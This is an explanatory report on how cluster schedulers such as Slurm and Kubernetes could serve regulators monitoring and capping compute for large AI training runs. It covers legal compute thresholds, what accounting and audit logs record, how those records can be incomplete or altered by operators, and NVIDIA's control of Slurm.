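# Using cluster schedulers and orchestration software to govern AI training compute

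## What a cluster scheduler is and why regulators might use one

A cluster scheduler is a program that divides a computing cluster's machines among its users. Users specify what they want to run and how many machines they need. The scheduler queues the requests, starts each one when enough machines are free, and records who used what and for how long. Universities and national laboratories have run their supercomputers this way for decades, and AI companies now train large models with the same kind of software. Some people who work on AI regulation have therefore become interested in what data center software already records and controls. A government, a cloud company or the parties to an international agreement might use this software to track very large training runs or stop one.

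### From a request to a training run

An AI cluster is a group of computers on a fast network that can work together on one task. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses "node" for a single computer in a cluster and "AI accelerator" for the specialized chip that does the arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a node commonly holds eight of them. The data center is the building that houses the cluster and its power and cooling systems.

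Suppose a developer wants to train a new language model on 8,000 GPUs, spread across 1,000 machines, called nodes, with eight GPUs each. Training means passing huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its predictions improve. An engineer writes a short file that requests 1,000 nodes for up to 14 days and names the account to charge and the program to run. The engineer submits this file to the scheduler as a job, which is one unit of work with a request for machines and time. If other people's jobs are occupying the cluster, the new job waits until 1,000 nodes are free. The scheduler then assigns the nodes, launches the program and logs the start time. When the program finishes, crashes or reaches its time limit, the scheduler logs the end time and gives the nodes to the next job in the queue.

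Fourteen days will probably not be enough, so the engineer submits another job that continues from the last saved copy of the weights. With 8,000 chips, some hardware will fail during training, and each failure may require another restart. Smaller jobs test settings before the main run, and others refine the finished model afterward. A training run can easily consist of dozens of jobs, and the engineer doesn't have to label them as parts of one whole. The scheduler records usage for each job, while the laws described below are based on usage for each model. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in using schedulers to enforce those laws, even when nobody splits up a run on purpose.

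Once the model is ready, the developer runs it to answer customers' questions. This is called inference, and it also needs GPUs, often the same ones used for training. An inference service has no natural end, so engineers tend to manage it with an orchestrator, software that starts, places, restarts and stops programs packed in containers (bundles of a program and everything it needs to run). Kubernetes is the best-known orchestrator, and Slurm is the best-known scheduler for large scientific and AI jobs. Their uses overlap, since many companies also train models under Kubernetes. In both cases, one layer of software controls which program gets which chips and leaves a record of it.

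### Why regulators count compute

AI developers need computing power, or compute, as well as data, algorithms and skilled staff. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. It is detectable because advanced training takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a supplier can withhold chips from a particular buyer, while a published algorithm is open to everyone. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with only a handful of companies, and at some steps only one, designing the chips, making them and building the machines that make them.

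A scheduler could help regulators mainly by measuring compute use and restricting access to it. It records how many chips each job uses and for how long, and it can block a job from running.

The usual measure of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Rough arithmetic shows how large the numbers in the law are. If each GPU in the example sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in a well-run job, then 8,000 of them perform 10^25 operations in 36 days and 10^26 in just under a year. A single chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10^26, so a threshold of this size covers clusters but not ordinary users.

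Heim, Anderljung and Belfield concede several weaknesses in the case for regulating compute. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the compute and cost needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed compute threshold catches fewer of the models it was meant to catch. How much this matters depends on whether the danger lies in relative or absolute ability. The most capable models at any time will probably still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as adding compute keeps improving models. But the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill falls every year and eventually drops below any fixed threshold. Some specialised models have always been below the threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. They also warn that intrusive monitoring could leak commercial secrets, infringe civil liberties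 and entrench whoever controls the chips. All of these problems apply to monitoring through a scheduler. Its records can show that somebody used a lot of compute, which is at best a proxy for having built something dangerous.

### The thresholds now in law

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first prominent threshold. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which no model had reached at the time. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

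Three states use this number in their laws, though only California's threshold is in force as of December 2026. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of that state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which has the same threshold and starting date, but its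 duties to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits begin only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Anyone using a scheduler to measure a model's total training compute needs to know which jobs count. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may both happen months after the main run and on different machines. Someone has to add those jobs to the original ones, including jobs that built on a model the developer had trained earlier.

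The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so classes it as a model with systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's AI Office has enforced the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

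None of these thresholds is settled. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield counted three or four models above the EU threshold in March 2024. Two years later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology may recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to adopt it (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

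Federal action could also override the American thresholds. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also override them. Good records of chip time could be used to apply a new threshold, so a monitoring scheme that keeps them would be less fragile than one built around a particular number.

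### Four roles for the company that supplies the chips

The European and state duties fall on the model's developer, which must also work out whether it has crossed the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The obvious source for checking a claim about training compute is whoever supplied the compute.

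This is the proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Heim, Fist and colleagues compare compute providers with airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding, and with banks, which do much the same for money. They give providers four roles:

- As a **securer**, the provider protects the building, the hardware and the network, so that nobody steals the model or its training data.
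- As a **record keeper**, it retains information on who its customers are and how much they use. Providers already collect most of this for billing.
- As a **verifier**, it actively checks a customer's identity and claims. If the developer in the example reports that its 8,000 GPUs trained several small models and no large one, the provider compares that story with the actual pattern of use.
- As an **enforcer**, it limits or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules, or withholds the machines until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

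Heim, Fist and colleagues expect providers to hold much of this recorded information privately and release it only under existing legal powers. Providers would report proactively only in cases such as very large training runs.

They rated record keeping and account suspension "highly feasible" in 2024 because providers already did both. They thought providers could feasibly estimate the compute of large workloads and could likely tell large-scale training from inference. Providers could not check what data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Because the scheduler provides coarse facts about a workload but very few of the finer details, it is better suited to enforcing a compute threshold than most other rules.

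### Logging, attesting and capping

A scheduler could contribute to such a scheme in three ways, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The scheduler could log the developer's job, as schedulers already do. The record holds an account name, the number of nodes, and the start and end times. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours they ran gives GPU-hours, which can be used to estimate FLOP.

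A cluster scheduler could help with attestation, which means giving an outsider reason to believe the scheduler's log. An ordinary job record is an entry in a file or database that anyone with administrator rights can change. Attestation relies on a secret key inside the hardware. The chip uses this key to sign a statement of what software the machine is running, and an outsider can check the signature without trusting the machine's owner. A regulator might use this to confirm that a cluster runs an unmodified scheduler. The signature would provide no evidence about chips elsewhere that the scheduler does not manage.

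The scheduler could also cap compute use, by refusing the request for 1,000 nodes at the outset or by ending the job when the account has used up its allowance. Cluster administrators routinely impose such limits to stay within budget and share resources fairly. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield suggest a more speculative version in which several parties hold cryptographic keys to a training run's "start switch", so that none of them could begin it alone. Their precedent is the lock on nuclear weapons that needs more than one authorised person to open.

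### Who could alter the records

How useful this is to a regulator depends on who has administrator rights over the scheduler. Whoever has those rights is the cluster's operator, and there are three common arrangements for who that is.

A cloud provider may run the scheduler for its customers, or tenants. The developer in the example then submits its job to a system it does not control. It can give the job a misleading name or spread the work over several accounts, but it cannot rewrite the provider's count of nodes and hours. The provider could change the count, and although it has a good reason to keep it accurate because it bills customers by it, it may also have a stake in the customer's success. Heim, Fist and colleagues point out that many prominent AI companies are large cloud companies or have partnerships with one, as OpenAI had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google.

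A developer may instead rent bare machines and install its own copy of Slurm or Kubernetes. It then administers the scheduler, so it could edit or delete the job records, or never turn on record keeping. The provider still has evidence that the developer cannot alter, such as the lease on 1,000 nodes and perhaps readings of power and network traffic. The lease sets an upper limit on the compute the developer could have used on those machines, but it does not show whether the chips were used for six months to train one model, train twenty, or serve customers.

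Finally, a developer may own the cluster. It can then alter both the scheduler's records and those that might contradict them, such as the machines' own measurements and the data center's logs. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that such a company should count as a compute provider, so that it cannot escape the rules by calling its usage internal. That would close a gap in the law, but the company would still control the records of its own usage. A regulator who doubted those records would need evidence from chip sales, the electricity supplier, an on-site inspector, or hardware whose signatures the owner cannot forge.

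## How Slurm and Kubernetes admit, place and record a job

Suppose an engineer wants to train a language model on 1,024 GPUs, in 128 nodes with eight GPUs each. Slurm and Kubernetes would both check the request, find machines and start the program, but they would leave different records. Slurm can write one accounting entry for the whole job, whereas Kubernetes can log each request that users and components make to the cluster, and somebody would have to reconstruct the job from those logs.

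### The job in Slurm

Slurm is a set of background programs that run on the cluster's machines. According to the *Overview* from SchedMD, which develops Slurm, a central controller called slurmctld manages the queue, and a program called slurmd waits for work on every node. An optional program called slurmdbd writes accounting records to a database.

The engineer logs in to the cluster and uses the command "sbatch" to submit a short script requesting 128 nodes, with eight GPUs each, for up to 14 days. As SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* explains, the request goes to slurmctld along with the engineer's user and group numbers. Slurmctld runs it through any "job submit" plugins, small add-on programs that administrators can install to change incoming requests. It then checks that the engineer may use the chosen partition (a named group of nodes with its own rules) and that the request is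 within the engineer's limits. Slurmctld could enforce a cap on training compute at this stage. The engineer gets a job number or an error code almost immediately.

If no other runnable job has a higher priority, slurmctld looks for nodes right away. Otherwise it only confirms that the job could run on an empty cluster and puts it in the queue. When the job's turn comes, slurmctld picks 128 nodes, taking into account how the network connects them. If too few are free, some sites let slurmctld stop lower-priority jobs.

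The job now has an allocation, a claim on those 128 nodes for a limited time, and the script starts on one of them. To launch the training program on all 128, the script runs the command "srun", which creates a job step, a piece of work inside the job. Slurmctld issues a digitally signed credential that lists the machines this step may use. The copy of slurmd on the step's first node checks the signature and forwards the launch request to the others. The signature controls who can start programs inside the cluster, but it doesn't prove anything to an outsider about what ran.

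If somebody cancels the job or the 14 days run out, slurmctld notifies slurmd on every node. Slurmd sends the program a signal to stop, waits a set number of seconds and then kills whatever is still running.

### What the accounting record contains

If the cluster uses slurmdbd, the database holds one record for the job as a whole and one for each step. The manual page SchedMD's *sacct*, which covers the command for reading these records, lists more than a hundred fields. Most concern processor time, memory and disk use. For measuring training compute, only a few matter. If the job ran for nine days and then a node broke down, they might look like this:

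| Field | Example | What it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JobID | 48213 | The job's number |
| User, Account | dkim, research | Who ran the job, and which account Slurm charged |
| JobName | exp7 | Any text the user likes |
| AllocTRES | node=128, gres/gpu=1024 | The machines and chips allocated |
| NodeList | gpu[001-128] | Which machines they were |
| Start, End | 2 March 09:00, 11 March 09:00 | When the job ran |
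| State | NODE_FAIL | How it ended: completed, failed, cancelled, out of time and so on |

A separate field records the exit code, the number the job script returned when it ended. An auditor can work out from these fields that the job used 1,024 GPUs for 216 hours, or 221,184 GPU-hours.

Slurm records a job's GPU count only if an administrator has configured it to. According to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, Slurm by default tracks processors, memory, nodes, energy and a few other resources, but not GPUs. In the SchedMD support ticket *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*, an administrator reports getting GPU figures only after adding the cluster's GPU types to the configuration. If each node has eight GPUs, an auditor without those figures could multiply the job's node count by eight. This works when the job has its nodes to itself, but overstates its GPU use when it shares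 them with other jobs.

Job records are also optional. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes a "nojobs" setting, under which Slurm enforces usage limits but stores no information about individual jobs. It suggests this for sites that want limits but don't much care about utilisation. A cluster operator could therefore cap users' jobs and have no job history to show a regulator.

No field records the model, the training data, the purpose of the job or the number of FLOP performed. The GPU-hours would be the same if the GPUs had sat idle for all nine days. If an administrator turns on GPU tracking, the record also includes GPU memory use and how busy the GPUs were. Those figures would reveal a completely idle job, but they wouldn't give the number of FLOP.

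The best clues to a job's purpose are the command that submitted it and the directory it ran in. If administrators enable it, Slurm also stores the script itself and the settings in force when it ran. The script might contain a line such as "python train.py --config exp7.yaml", which suggests training, and exp7.yaml probably gives the size of the model. But Slurm doesn't save the files a script refers to, so the engineer may have edited or deleted exp7.yaml by the time an auditor looks.

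Slurm also lets users attach a comment to a job, or a "workload characterization key", a label that groups jobs from different accounts. A regulator who wanted every job to carry a model's name could use these fields without new software. The difficulty would be getting people to fill them in correctly, and the comment can be edited later.

### The same job in Kubernetes

According to SchedMD's *Kubernetes Operator for Slurm Clusters*, Kubernetes excels at workloads that each fit on a single node, so a training run across 128 nodes suits Slurm better. But a company that already runs its other software on Kubernetes may prefer to train there too.

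Kubernetes runs work in pods, each made up of one or more containers that run together on the same machine. The engineer describes a job of 128 pods that each need eight GPUs and sends the description to the API server. This component handles every request to read or change the state of the cluster. It verifies who sent the request and whether that user may create jobs. It then runs admission checks, which can change or reject the request, much like Slurm's plugins. If the request passes, the API server stores it, and another component creates the 128 pods.

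At this point the pods have not been assigned to nodes. The scheduler takes each waiting pod, rules out nodes that don't have eight free GPUs, ranks the rest and assigns the pod to the best one. An agent called the kubelet runs on every node. It starts the containers of any pod assigned to that node and reports to the API server when they start, finish or fail.

All these messages pass through the API server, so its audit log could in principle cover the job's whole life. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes the log as a security tool for finding out what happened, when, and who initiated it. The API server logs nothing unless an administrator supplies a policy file that sets the level of detail for each kind of request.

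At the "Metadata" level, a log entry includes the user, the time and the type of object, but not the content of the request. An auditor would learn that dkim created a job at 08:55, but not that dkim requested 1,024 GPUs for it. The "Request" level adds the content: the number of pods, the GPUs for each, the container image name and often the command that starts the program. A log at this level can show more about a job's purpose than a basic Slurm record does.

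Even so, the log has no single entry like Slurm's, which lists 1,024 GPUs, a start time and an end time. To calculate GPU-hours, an auditor would have to match the creation of each of the 128 pods with its assignment to a node and the later reports on its status. Some of that information can easily be missing. For example, the sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation logs requests about pods in full but records only metadata for changes to a pod's status. Under that policy, an auditor could tell that the kubelet sent a report at 09:00 on 11 March, but not whether the pod had finished, crashed or just started.

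### Why training needs all its machines at once

During training, each of the 1,024 GPUs does part of the calculation. Every few seconds they have to combine their results before any of them can continue. If one GPU is missing, the other 1,023 wait. A scheduler that finds machines for only 100 of the 128 pods therefore reserves 800 GPUs while no training happens.

Kubernetes normally places pods one at a time, so a large job can get some of its machines while it waits for the rest. Slurm avoids this by allocating all of a job's nodes together. *Workload-Aware Scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36*, a blog post by helayoty, describes a 512-GPU run in which 400 workers get machines and 112 are still waiting, leaving 400 GPUs doing no useful work. Two large jobs can also block each other permanently if each holds half the cluster and waits for the other half. The idle GPUs still count as allocated,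 so an auditor who estimates compute from allocations will overestimate it.

Companies usually solve this with add-ons. Kueue holds a job until there is enough quota for all its pods, then passes them to the default Kubernetes scheduler. Volcano is a separate scheduler that places a group of pods only when a minimum number of them can start together, a method called gang scheduling. Both also add queues and priorities, which Slurm has built in.

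Kubernetes is now adding built-in gang scheduling. A basic version came with release 1.35 (Kubernetes, 2026), and in September the project promoted it to beta, the last stage before general release (Kubernetes, 2026). It is still off by default (Kubernetes, *Workload API*). Even after an administrator turns it on, Kubernetes still places the pods one by one for a job that isn't set to use it. The September release also has an early version of a feature that joins several groups of pods, such as the training workers and the program that coordinates them, into one workload. This could help an auditor add up the parts of a run, but only those that an engineer submits together.

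### Slurm inside Kubernetes

Operators can use Slurm and Kubernetes together. SchedMD, now part of the chip designer NVIDIA, develops a free project called Slinky that combines them in two ways, and the job's record is kept in a different place in each.

One Slinky program, slurm-operator, runs an entire Slurm cluster inside Kubernetes. Slurm's controller, its accounting program and each node's copy of slurmd all run in pods. The engineer still submits jobs with sbatch, and Slurm still assigns them to nodes. SchedMD's *Slinky CUG2025* (2025) states that Kubernetes does not schedule or manage these jobs. The 1,024-GPU job would therefore appear in Slurm's accounting database as usual. The Kubernetes audit log would contain only 128 long-lived pods, one for each machine, so someone who inspected only Kubernetes could not tell which training jobs had run or when each began and ended.

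NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* reports that the company already trains language models under slurm-operator every day, on clusters that reach 1,000 or more nodes and over 8,000 GPUs. The accounting database can be hosted inside the cluster or by an outside service. Operators can label measurements from each GPU with the Slurm job number, which would let an auditor compare a job's record with what the chips were doing at the time.

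With the other program, slurm-bridge, the engineer keeps working in Kubernetes. According to SchedMD, when a new pod arrives, an admission step changes the scheduler named in its description so that Slurm places it. The Kubernetes audit log then contains the original request, but Slurm determines where the pod runs, so an auditor would probably want records from both systems.

Slurm clusters can run without accounting. NVIDIA publishes ready-made configurations for GPU clusters, and its *Slurm Accounting* lists three options for those that use Slurm: no accounting (the default), a database that the customer provides, or a database that the configuration installs. The customer is responsible for backing up either kind of database.

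### Managed services and who holds the logs

Cloud companies also sell Slurm as a managed service. In Google's version, Google sets up the controller and customers submit jobs from a login node. Google Cloud's *Slurm orchestration in Cluster Director* advertises that customers don't need to maintain the control plane, which makes the scheduling decisions. Customers can read the cluster's audit logs in Google's log viewer, according to Google Cloud's *View audit logs*.

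Google Cloud's *Orchestration* says that Google enables accounting on every cluster in a related service, the training clusters on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Customers still manage the Slurm user accounts and can change many of Slurm's settings. In Google's example, the customer sets AccountingStorageEnforce, which accepts the value "nojobs" in ordinary Slurm. Google may well block that value, but a regulator would want to check whether it does.

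Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives customers more control over the records. AWS (2025) announced that its Parallel Computing Service would run the accounting database for customers who turn accounting on. Since March 2026, customers have also been able to choose how long to keep the data and who can view it, according to AWS (2026). A month later, AWS (2026) added audit logs for the scheduler. The service can produce a log entry for each finished job, but customers must turn this on and choose where the entries go. According to AWS, the entries list the type of every machine but not the number of GPUs, so an auditor would have to look up how many GPUs each type has.

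| Arrangement | Where the job's record is | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slurm on the operator's own cluster | The operator's accounting database | The operator |
| Kubernetes on the operator's own cluster | The API server's log files, or a remote log service | The operator, through the audit policy |
| Slurm inside Kubernetes (slurm-operator) | Slurm's database, inside the cluster or elsewhere | Whoever installed Slurm |
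| Google's Slurm training clusters | Slurm accounting, on for every cluster | Google turns it on; the customer manages accounts and settings |
| AWS Parallel Computing Service | A database that AWS runs | The customer turns it on and sets how long records last |
| Google's managed Kubernetes | Google's logging service | Google supplies the audit policy |

The last row follows from Google Cloud's *Audit policy*. On its managed Kubernetes, Google supplies the file that determines what the API server logs, so those logs are a better source for a regulator than logs from a cluster whose owner writes the policy. AWS runs the accounting database, but the customer decides whether anything is recorded in it. A rule that only required cloud companies to hand over their customers' scheduler records might yield nothing from a customer who never enabled accounting. The rule would also have to require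 the provider to turn accounting on, or else to hand over its billing records for the machines.

### How honest records mislead

Job names are a poor guide to what a job did. Engineers choose them for their own convenience, and many don't choose one. In the sample log entries that AWS publishes, every job is named "wrap", which Slurm assigns when a user submits a bare command instead of a script. The account field is empty in every entry.

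Restarts can make a run look much smaller than it was. Suppose Slurm had automatically requeued the job when the node failed on 11 March, and the job had restarted that day and finished four days later. Slurm keeps the job number after a requeue but creates a new record with a new submission time. The sacct command shows only the latest record by default, so an auditor who looked up job 48213 would find 98,304 GPU-hours instead of the true total of 319,488. The earlier record would still be in the database, where the "--duplicates" option can retrieve it, and the "Restarts" field would contain a 1. But if the engineer had resubmitted the script by hand, the new job would have a new number and no field linking it to the old one.

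A long allocation causes the opposite problem. A team might reserve all 128 nodes for 30 days and use them for two training runs, a dozen short experiments and some tests of a finished model. Slurm lets users run any combination of steps inside an allocation, and the main record would contain a single job of 737,280 GPU-hours. If the team started each program with srun, the step records would separate them. But many teams use their own launching tools, which can put all the programs in one step. A regulator could then mistake the whole job for one very large training run.

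Records sometimes go missing because of technical faults. If Slurm's accounting program stops responding, the controller saves new records to send later, but starts dropping them if the outage lasts too long. The Kubernetes API server can also drop log entries when it sends them to a remote service in batches and new entries arrive faster than it can send them. Kubernetes has a stricter mode, in which a request fails if the API server can't log its arrival. A regulator could require that mode for large clusters, but a logging failure would then stop new jobs from starting.

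Administrators also delete old records to save space. Slurm keeps job records forever by default, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*. Once an administrator sets an age limit, Slurm deletes older records without archiving them unless archiving is also on. Total usage for each account can be kept longer, but an auditor can't work out from it which jobs made up the total. With a limit of 12 months, a developer could lose the record of a model's main training run before later fine-tuning took the model over a legal threshold. The Kubernetes audit log has limits on the age, number and size of its files. Logs on a rented cloud machine can disappear when the customer gives the machine back, which is one reason Microsoft recommends collecting them centrally.

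Some sites never delete job information. In the October 2025 support ticket *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, Nielsen describes such a policy, with records that go back years, and asks for a way to delete the stored job scripts separately. A SchedMD employee had explained that scripts and job records share one age limit, and that sites which store scripts may want a shorter limit because scripts take up so much space. On AWS, customers also pay for accounting records by the gigabyte each month, as Torabi notes on the company's blog. So an administrator who saves the scripts, which offer the best evidence of what a job was for, has more reason to delete the whole record early.

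## Who owns and controls the scheduling software

In April 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren called Slurm a "chokepoint" in a letter to the US secretaries of energy and defense (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). NVIDIA had bought SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, four months earlier, and Warren feared that it would use the software against rival chip designers. A chokepoint would also interest AI regulators, because a government could order Slurm's maintainer to build in compute reporting and clusters everywhere would start reporting. This would only work if the largest training runs depended on Slurm and the maintainer could control the copies that other companies run. Some leading AI developers do use Slurm, but several have built their own schedulers, and Slurm's licence lets anyone change the software.

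### Which schedulers AI developers use

SchedMD says Slurm helps run about 60% of the world's supercomputers (Cherney and Nellis, Reuters, April 2026). NVIDIA says that more than half of the top 10 and top 100 systems in the TOP500, a ranking of the fastest supercomputers, use it. Both figures come from Slurm's owner and cover supercomputers, many of which forecast the weather or simulate physics, so Slurm's share of AI training clusters could be quite different.

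Cherney and Nellis found that Meta, the French company Mistral and Anthropic use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of AI training. But Meta used its own scheduler, MAST, to train the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't use Slurm and relies on a method that builds on Google technology. That technology is almost certainly Kubernetes, which Google originally developed. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure* seeks people to run very large Kubernetes clusters for training its most advanced models. Its advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Fleet Infrastructure* mentions building scheduling and quota systems.

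Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's head of infrastructure, spoke at an Amazon conference in late 2025, and Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. DasSarma said that Amazon's managed Kubernetes service runs over 99% of the capacity Anthropic uses at AWS. Kubernetes' default scheduler places the CPU workloads there. For large training jobs, Anthropic wrote its own scheduler, Cartographer, which assigns all of a job's pods to machines at once. According to AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads*, Amazon trains its own Nova models on the same service, which supports up to 100,000 nodes in one cluster.

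Smaller organisations can write schedulers too. The nonprofit institute Ai2 described its own in Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* in October 2026.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, where Slurm originated, has partly moved to another scheduler, Flux. According to LLNL, Flux runs on El Capitan, which was still the world's fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 edition covered by ADMIN Magazine's *El Capitan Holds #1 Spot on TOP500 List*. Most of the laboratory's clusters still use Slurm, but it is moving some of them to Flux. To ease the change, LLNL (2025) provides replacements for the usual Slurm commands, so an engineer can still type "sbatch" to send a request to Flux. Flux Framework's *Migrating from Slurm* warns that restarting Flux kills running jobs, and that administrators have to reserve machines for a future date by hand.

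A reporting rule that named Slurm would cover many university and government machines and some work at AI companies. It would have missed the main Llama 3 training run, and would miss OpenAI's training and Anthropic's large jobs on AWS. A rule that applied to any software that assigns chips to jobs would cover more.

### NVIDIA's purchases

NVIDIA has bought three makers of cluster software since 2022, starting with Bright Computing, whose program helped administrators set up and manage clusters. Dominic Daninger, an executive at Nor-Tech, which builds NVIDIA systems for customers, described what followed in CRN's *Nvidia Bought Slurm's Creator*. A licence had typically cost hundreds of dollars per node per year. NVIDIA began charging per GPU, and in late 2024 it started selling the program only as part of a larger software suite at $4,500 per GPU per year, or $36,000 for an eight-GPU node.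 Daninger said support also got worse, and Nor-Tech mostly stopped using the program. In May 2025 NVIDIA released a free version, without support, for systems with up to eight GPUs.

Industry sources also told Cherney and Nellis that NVIDIA had tuned Bright's software for its own chips, so that it ran less well on other chips unless users did extra work. NVIDIA disputes this and says the software supports nearly any cluster.

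NVIDIA next bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software schedules AI jobs on Kubernetes. The deal closed in late December 2024 for a reported $700 million, according to Silicon Republic's *Nvidia to make Run:ai open source following acquisition* (2025). The European Commission had already investigated the purchase and approved it without conditions. In its statement, which EU Reporter reprinted as *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*, the Commission found that NVIDIA probably dominates the market for data center GPUs, but that customers had credible alternatives to Run:ai and could build such software themselves. The finding about alternatives counts against the idea that scheduling software is a chokepoint, although Run:ai was a small company with negligible revenue, and Slurm is much harder to replace.

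NVIDIA then gave away Run:ai's software in stages. It first released the scheduling component, KAI Scheduler, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In October 2026 it published the source code of the whole platform (NVIDIA, 2026).

NVIDIA then acquired SchedMD, which develops Slurm, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia strengthens open-source strategy with SchedMD acquisition*, SchedMD had about 40 employees and hundreds of customers, including cloud providers and AI companies. NVIDIA promised to keep Slurm "open-source, vendor-neutral software" and to continue supporting those customers.

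Five people who spoke to Cherney and Nellis doubted that this neutrality would last. They feared that NVIDIA would favour itself in small ways, such as by writing updates for its own chips before those of competitors like AMD. Other users hoped that NVIDIA's money would pay for improvements they had long wanted. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) offers some evidence of neutrality, since the version due in May 2026 included better support for Slingshot, HPE's competitor to NVIDIA's InfiniBand network.

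Warren's letter described the purchase as turning free software into a proprietary product, but the existing code remains open source. The letter's more plausible concern is that NVIDIA could keep some future features out of the free version.

NVIDIA has also moved further into Kubernetes. *Nvidia opens NVKE and NVKR to manage Kubernetes on GPU infrastructure* (Kerner, 2026) reported in November that the company had opened two tools of its own, which it says will not replace the mainstream versions of Kubernetes. NVIDIA now leads in AI chips and maintains two of the main programs for allocating them. It would be an obvious company for a regulator to approach, though it profits when its customers use more compute.

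### What the licence allows

Slurm is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (InfoWorld, *Nvidia’s SchedMD acquisition puts open-source AI scheduling under scrutiny*, 2026). Anyone may run the program, read and change its source code, or "fork" it by developing a separate version from that code. People who distribute a changed version must also offer its source code, but a company that only runs a changed version on its own machines doesn't have to disclose the changes.

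If a law required NVIDIA to add a feature to Slurm that notifies a regulator whenever a job passes one million GPU-hours, a cluster operator could still prevent the notifications, even though NVIDIA had complied. The operator could delete the code and rebuild the program, which would probably take a competent engineer less than a day. The operator could also keep using an older version, block the outgoing message at the firewall or switch to another scheduler.

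The law would therefore have to place the duty on whoever runs the cluster and penalize them for disabling the feature. The regulator would need attestation to check compliance.

Open source also has advantages for a regulator. Operators and their lawyers could read the reporting code and confirm that it sends only what the law requires, which might make them more willing to accept it. A government could also add this code without NVIDIA's permission, by paying someone to write it, publishing its own version of Slurm and requiring large clusters to run that version.

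### What the maintainer can still influence

NVIDIA can't force a change on an unwilling operator, but most operators have no reason to hide anything and little interest in maintaining their own scheduler. Manish Rawat, an analyst at TechInsights, told InfoWorld that owning SchedMD gives NVIDIA "soft power rather than hard lock-in".

NVIDIA's most useful power as Slurm's maintainer is probably its control over default settings. If it turned on GPU tracking in Slurm and accounting in its ready-made cluster configurations, both off by default, many clusters would start keeping usable records without any law requiring it. NVIDIA can also improve the records. Jacobsen describes an identifier, introduced in the November 2025 version, that is never reused and, unlike the job number, changes whenever Slurm requeues a job. An auditor could use it to match Slurm's records with those of other systems.

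NVIDIA also decides when updates come out and how long it supports them. According to Jacobsen, it releases a major version every six months and supports each for 18 months, and only supported versions get security fixes. If a new version added a reporting feature, an operator could stay on the previous one and still get security fixes for about a year. After that, the operator would have to write its own fixes or copy them from newer versions.

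Support contracts matter most to organisations without their own Slurm experts. According to NVIDIA's *Slurm*, customers must show they are entitled to support before filing a request. NVIDIA could refuse to help customers who had altered the reporting code, and some would have no other source of support. Warren's letter cites a US Air Force intelligence squadron whose market research found only one company, SchedMD, that could provide the Slurm support it needed.

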